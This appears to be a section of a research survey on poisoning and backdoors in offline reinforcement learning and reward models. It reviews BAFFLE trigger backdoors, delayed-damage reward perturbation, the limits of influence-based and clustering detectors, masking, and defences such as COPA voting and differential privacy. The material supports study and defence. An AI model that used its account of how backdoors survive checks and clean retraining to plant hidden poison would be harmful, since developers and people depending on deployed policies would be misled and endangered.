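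A backdoor is even harder to detect with held-out data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a poisoned reward model in which one meaningless token reverses the preference between two answers. If the trusted set doesn't contain that token, the poisoned records may have little influence on the loss on that set and so rank low. The paper looks for signs of instability in the model's internal features instead of tracing the training records.

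A more useful attribution target might be the reward of an answer that the trained policy gives, minus the reward of an answer that a person considers better. In the example, this gap would be 2, however rare the bad answer was originally. The reviewer would still need human judgement, but only for answers the policy has learned to give.

The influence scores for this target would cover only the reward model. Liu and colleagues have also applied RL-IF to the next stage, training a language model to produce less toxic text. Filtering with their scores made training more than three times as fast on average, but a fixed classifier supplied the rewards. Tracing a reversed comparison through to the policy's answers would also require calculating how the resulting change in the reward model alters each policy update.

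## Backdoors and delayed damage in offline datasets

Before using a policy, a developer normally checks that it earns a reasonable total reward. Some poison has no visible effect on this check. A backdoor makes a policy misbehave only when a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in its observations. Another kind of poison does its damage after the policy continues learning from its own experience. Influence estimates can miss both, because they measure a record's effect on a chosen attribution target, and the obvious targets describe ordinary behaviour.

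### Policies that fail when a trigger appears

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in four public offline datasets. Three contain records from the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The fourth, Carla-Lane, contains camera images from a simulated car that has to stay in its lane. The researchers altered 10% of the records in each dataset and trained policies with nine offline learning methods, including conservative Q-learning (CQL).

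The table gives averages over the nine methods. Drops in total reward are measured on a scale where 0 is a very poor policy and 1 is the best policy trained on unaltered data. The trigger was present for 20 consecutive steps. The last two columns show how well activation clustering, which Delta-Influence also used as a baseline, found the false records.

| Task | Fall without trigger | Fall with trigger | Precision | True positive rate |
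|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 64.7% | 18.7% | 35.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 47.4% | 39.4% | 49.5% |

Without the trigger, performance fell by only 3.4% on average, and much of that drop came from one unstable method on Hopper. A developer would probably attribute such a small difference to chance.

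Twenty steps are 2% of a full run in the robot tasks. When the researchers instead showed the trigger on 20 separate steps across the run, performance fell much less, by 28%, 13% and 15%. A robot can presumably recover from one bad action more easily than from twenty in a row.

Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine methods is immune. That is fair as an average over tasks, but the damage varied a lot. In Carla-Lane, the three methods that drove best without the trigger lost 36%, 36% and 9% of their performance when it appeared. The average loss was higher, at 47%, because of methods that drove badly even without the trigger.

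Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors. The researchers trained each policy on the original versions of the records they had altered, for a tenth of the original training time. Performance with the trigger improved by 8.1% on HalfCheetah and by less than 4% on the other tasks, except Walker2d, where it got slightly worse. One likely reason is that the clean records contain no triggered states, so nothing in them contradicts what the policy learned from the altered records.

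### Detection depends on the learner

In this test, activation clustering split the policy's internal responses into two groups and flagged the smaller one if it held less than 35% of the observations. If the test observations contained the same share of poison as the datasets, flagging at random would give a precision of about 10%, so the averages for Hopper and HalfCheetah are no better than guessing.

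Some individual results were much better than the averages, though. On Carla-Lane, activation clustering found every false record with CQL and raised no false alarms. It also found every one with implicit Q-learning, at 89% precision, but found none with three other learning methods. All nine policies had learned from the same poisoned dataset, so the difference came from how each learner represented the data.

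Gong and colleagues conclude that activation clustering does not detect the attack effectively. That seems too pessimistic for Carla-Lane, because a developer could train several learners just to inspect the data and then check a sample from each flagged group. In the robot tasks, checking a sample might not help, because an altered sensor reading can look normal to a person, unlike the visible mark in a Carla-Lane camera image. Gong and colleagues suggest that this visibility explains the higher detection rates for Carla-Lane.

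The researchers also tried two other detectors. Spectral signatures looks for records that make the model's internal responses stand out along one main direction, and it must be told how many records to flag. They set this to 1.2 times the number of poisoned records, though a real reviewer wouldn't know how many were poisoned. The detector found 11% of the poisoned records on Hopper, 7% on HalfCheetah and 31% on Walker2d, whereas flagging the same number of records at random would find 12%. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained policy, and it identified only two of the 36 poisoned policies.

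### Damage that begins with online fine-tuning

Developers often train a policy on a log and then let it improve through its own experience, which is called online fine-tuning. Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, altered logged rewards in a way that harms this later step. Policies trained on the altered logs performed about as well as those trained on the originals, even in the real simulator, but their performance dropped after fine-tuning began.

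A small example shows how a policy can pass the test and fail afterwards. Suppose action A has a true value of 5 and action B has a true value of 1, and the log contains many records of A but none of B. A cautious learner trained on clean data estimates their values at 5 and 0. If poisoned data raises both estimates by 6, to 11 and 6, the policy still prefers A and behaves as before.

During fine-tuning, the policy tries A and receives unpoisoned rewards, so A's estimated value falls towards 5. Once that estimate drops below 6, B looks better, though it is much worse. The policy has to try B repeatedly before B's estimated value falls too.

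Yu and colleagues give detailed results in an earlier version of the paper, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*. In the grid task FrozenLake, the policy's average reward during fine-tuning fell from 0.65 to 0.3, where 1 means reaching the goal every time. Adding the same amount to every reward did less harm, and the average stayed above 0.45.

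In the robot tasks, the researchers altered 2% of the transitions. Total reward during fine-tuning fell from about 3,000 to 2,600 on Hopper and from 3,800 to 2,500 on Walker2d. The Hopper result is less certain because the paper plots only the mean of five runs and doesn't show how much they varied. On Walker2d, the total reward of policies trained on the unaltered log fluctuated between about 3,200 and 4,000, so 2,500 is clearly below that range.

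The damage is temporary because fine-tuning adds unpoisoned data and the policy eventually recovers. But even a temporary drop in performance could be dangerous if the policy were driving a car. A developer might also not suspect an attack, since performance often drops at the start of fine-tuning even when the log is clean.

Rewards on Hopper range from 0 to 6, and the attack could change a reward by up to 5, with an average change of up to 4. A check for rewards outside the normal range might therefore find some of the altered rewards without influence estimates.

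### Choosing a target that the poison affects

An influence ranking based on ordinary performance has little signal for finding the false records in either case. Gong and colleagues also tried adding false records to the full clean dataset instead of replacing clean records. This lowered ordinary performance by an average of 0.3% on HalfCheetah and 0.6% on Carla-Lane. These figures approximate the effect of removing all the false records together. On HalfCheetah, the 0.3% is the combined effect of roughly 100,000 false records. Some could still have larger effects that cancel out, but even with exact scores, a reviewer would have little reason to expect the false records at the top of the ranking.

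In the example of actions A and B, the value of B is a better target than the gap between the two values. The poison raised the value of B from 0 to 6, but the gap is 5 with or without the poison, so removing all the false records doesn't change it. For delayed damage, a reviewer could therefore try targets based on the values of actions that are rare in the log. Neither version of the paper by Yu and colleagues tests this.

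To trace a backdoor with influence estimates, the reviewer needs a target that includes the trigger, which the reviewer usually doesn't know. If a car has already left its lane for no apparent reason, the images from just before may contain the trigger, and the reviewer can trace the poison from that bad output, as in image classification. Without such an incident, the reviewer may have no suitable target.

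Influence scores can be tiny even with the right target. Suppose a value model has one parameter for a bad action in an ordinary state and another, φ, for the same action when the trigger is present. The log contains ten false records with the trigger, each with a reward of 1, and a ridge penalty of 0.1 pulls φ towards zero. Training gives φ = 10/10.1, or about 0.99, when it should be 0.

Removing one of the ten false records does not change the value in the ordinary state. It lowers φ by only 0.00109 (the estimate is 0.00098), because the other nine records keep φ near 1. Removing all ten lowers φ by 0.99, about a hundred times the sum of the ten estimates.

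In this model the false records would still rank first for φ, because no other record affects it. In a deep network, where all states share parameters, approximation errors could easily exceed scores this small.

### False records that hide one another

The same problem arises when false rewards are mixed with honest ones. Suppose the attacker changes some of the ten rewards in the log from 1 to −9. A record's first-order removal effect on the mean is its distance from the mean divided by ten. With one false reward, the mean is 0, so the false record is 9 away from it and each honest record is 1 away. As the attacker adds more false rewards, the mean moves towards −9 and the false records stand out less.

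| False rewards | Mean | Distance, false | Distance, honest | Summed estimates for removing all false rewards | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −3 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With four false rewards, the false records still rank first by size of estimate, but the estimates account for only 60% of the damage. With five, the false and honest records tie, and with six, the honest records would rank first. The signs of the estimates still separate the two groups if the reviewer knows the mean should be higher.

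Removing two false records raises the mean by 2.0, but their estimates add up to 1.6. Correcting each estimate for its own leverage raises the sum only to 1.78, because each correction assumes that the other false record stays in the log. The correction has to use the group's combined leverage, which is 0.2 here and gives the right answer of 1.6/(1 − 0.2) = 2.0.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies a general version of this correction, the one-step Newton approximation. It recalculates the curvature without the removed group and is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is for the mean. It takes more computation than adding up influence scores because each group needs its own inverse Hessian.

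They also tested whether the simple sum is good enough in practice. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of training records from each. Each group contained 0.25% to 25% of the records. The groups included records with similar features, from the same class or with high influence. The rank correlation between the summed estimates and the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small.

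These results suggest that a reviewer could use influence to compare groups of records, for example by contributor. In one case study, Koh and colleagues examined a language dataset written by paid workers. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence on the model's test performance. The most prolific worker wrote about 9% of the data, and retraining without those examples made overall performance worse. Workers whose examples helped with some kinds of text tended to hurt with others, so their influence still depended on the choice of target.

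Another case study suggests that influence can be a misleading sign of error. Automatic rules labelled the dataset, and a rule's influence increased with the number of records it labelled but not with its accuracy.

The high correlations may not hold against an attacker. Koh and colleagues constructed groups for which the summed estimate and the more accurate Newton approximation had opposite signs. They also showed that the summed estimate is least accurate when few remaining records constrain the model in the same direction as the removed group. A backdoor creates this situation because only the false records contain the trigger. They tested only models with convex losses and left neural networks as an open question.

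### Searching for the worst group

A reviewer usually doesn't know which records belong together and has to search for the group. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt et al., 2024) examines whether removing fewer than 1% of the records could reverse a study's conclusion, a related question from economics and medicine. The paper mentions a microcredit trial in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed the result. Trying every possible group would take far too long, so analysts use approximations.

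Huang and colleagues tested these approximations on linear regression, where the conclusion depended on the sign of a slope. In one test, 1,000 ordinary points had a downward slope, and a single extreme point made the fitted line slope upwards. The influence function failed to pick out the extreme point because that point had pulled the line so close to itself that its error was almost zero. Similarly, a weakly penalised value model fits the lone false reward almost exactly. Calculating the exact effect of removing each point identified the extreme point immediately.

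In another test, ten outliers reversed the slope of 1,000 other points. Even ranking the points by the exact effect of removing each one alone didn't isolate the outliers. The top ten included both outliers and ordinary points, and removing those ten didn't change the sign of the slope. This is called masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another.

A greedy search found exactly the ten outliers. It removes the point with the largest effect, refits the line, recalculates all the effects and repeats. Each removal makes the remaining outliers easier to detect. The search also succeeded on three real datasets. In the largest, with measurements from 65,539 cells, removing 172 cells reversed the slope. Adding up the effects of single points found no suitable group in that dataset, even with up to 656 removals.

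In the smallest real example, a single sparrow was enough to reverse a relationship between body measurements, and both the influence function and the exact effects identified it. Huang and colleagues note that the record could be a typing mistake, a bird of another species or a correct measurement, but the search could not distinguish between these possibilities.

Greedy search can fail against deliberate poisoning. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which the version with exact effects failed, but they did construct adversarial datasets that defeated it. The search can also fail on the ten rewards if five are false and five are honest, because all ten then tie when ranked by size of effect. If the reviewer happens to remove an honest reward first, the mean falls to −4.56. The remaining honest rewards are then further from the mean than the false ones, so the search keeps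 deleting honest records.

In the backdoor example, removing nine of the ten false records lowers φ only from 0.99 to 0.91, and removing the last one lowers it to 0. A reviewer who stopped after a few removals because φ had barely changed would leave the backdoor in place.

Greedy search is practical for linear models. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 records with 50 variables, it took about 75 seconds on a laptop-class processor, compared with 0.05 seconds for adding up the exact effects of single removals. A deep value model would have to be retrained after each removal, which is infeasible with 100,000 false records. Removing records in large batches, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did, requires fewer training runs but makes masking more likely to distort the ranking.

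### No direct test found

A limited search found no experiment that scored the transitions in a poisoned deep offline dataset by influence and reported precision and true positive rate. Several studies come close. Gottesman and colleagues used hospital data with no planted poison. Lobo and colleagues and *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* measured the damage from poisoning but not how well it could be detected. Hiraoka and colleagues planted false rewards, but their agents collected their own data. Gong and colleagues reported precision and true positive rates on poisoned offline data, but for detectors that don't use influence.

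These datasets would suit a direct test because they are public and their false records are known. A researcher could train a value model on one of them, score every transition and count the false records among the top 10%. A random ranking would have a precision and a true positive rate of about 10%. Running the test once with an ordinary target and once with a triggered state would show how much the result depends on knowing the trigger. Activation clustering would also be worth including because it already does very well for some learners on Carla-Lane.

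### Voting among policies

Some defences avoid the problem by limiting what false records can do. *COPA* splits the log into parts, trains a separate policy on each part and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part from that trajectory's contents alone, so changing one trajectory can't move the others to a different part.

Adding or deleting a trajectory affects only one part of the dataset, so K such changes can alter at most K policies. Each altered policy can switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The winning action therefore cannot change if its lead is larger than 2K.

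Suppose 50 policies vote on what a car should do, with 30 for braking, 15 for accelerating and 5 for steering. Braking leads by 15 votes, so it still wins after any seven trajectories are added or deleted. *COPA* counts replacing a trajectory as one deletion and one addition, so the guarantee covers three replacements.

Some states have much narrower leads. An attacker might need to change only a few votes when a wrong action would do the most damage, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in the video game Pong. Two variants of *COPA* therefore add up votes over several recent states, which can widen the lead when the right action stays the same from one state to the next. One variant uses a fixed number of states, and the other chooses the number at each step to make the average lead as large as possible.

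*COPA* also gives a lower bound on the policy's total reward by considering every action that the attacker could cause at each step. This bound is the best possible for simple voting. Finding the best possible bound for voting over a fixed number of states is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known, and *COPA* uses a weaker bound that is quicker to compute.

The guarantee for a single action holds for any state, including one with a trigger. If the lead in that state is large enough, the policy acts as it would have without the poison. The reward bound is less useful against a backdoor because it assumes a clean environment where the trigger never appears.

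However, voting would not have stopped the *BAFFLE* attack. *COPA* counts altered trajectories, and *BAFFLE* spread its false records throughout the log. With 10% of the transitions altered at random, practically every 1,000-step trajectory contains some. All the policies would then train on altered data, and the guarantee would cover none of them. Splitting the log more finely would only leave each policy with less data.

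### Limiting the effect of each record

The noise that Liu and colleagues add during training comes from differential privacy, a technique originally developed to protect people whose data appear in a dataset. In the simplest version, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. Changing r records raises the limit to exp(rε).

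This also limits the damage to the expected total reward, as long as rewards can't be negative. If changing r records can't make any outcome less likely by more than a factor of exp(rε), the expected total reward stays at or above exp(−rε) times its original value. With ε = 0.001, at least half of the expected reward remains after 693 records are changed, which is about 7% of a 10,000-record log.

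Liu and colleagues report the same two figures for their defence. The 0.008% they give for *COPA* is less than one trajectory in a log of 10,000. Their analysis covers altered transitions as well as trajectories, so it can give a guarantee when false records are scattered, as they were in *BAFFLE*. But *BAFFLE* altered 10% of the data, and at that level the guaranteed share of the reward in the simple example would fall to 37%.

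These percentages are relative to the reward of a policy trained with the same noise on unpoisoned data. The noise lowers that reward, so a guarantee of half of it may be weak. The bound also applies to the average over many training runs, and a single run can do worse.

Differential privacy has an advantage against hidden poison because its guarantee holds even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Its limit on the effect of poisoned data applies to anything computed from the trained policy, including the policy's reward when the trigger is present. If a policy trained on honest data would ignore the trigger, a policy trained on the poisoned log must keep, on average, at least the guaranteed share of the honest policy's reward when the trigger is present.

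The limit could also cover delayed damage, but only if the value model was trained with the noise too and fine-tuning doesn't use the log. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the learner continued to train on the old log alongside the new data. The false rewards would then enter training again without protection. To keep the guarantee, a developer would have to discard the log before fine-tuning or continue adding noise.
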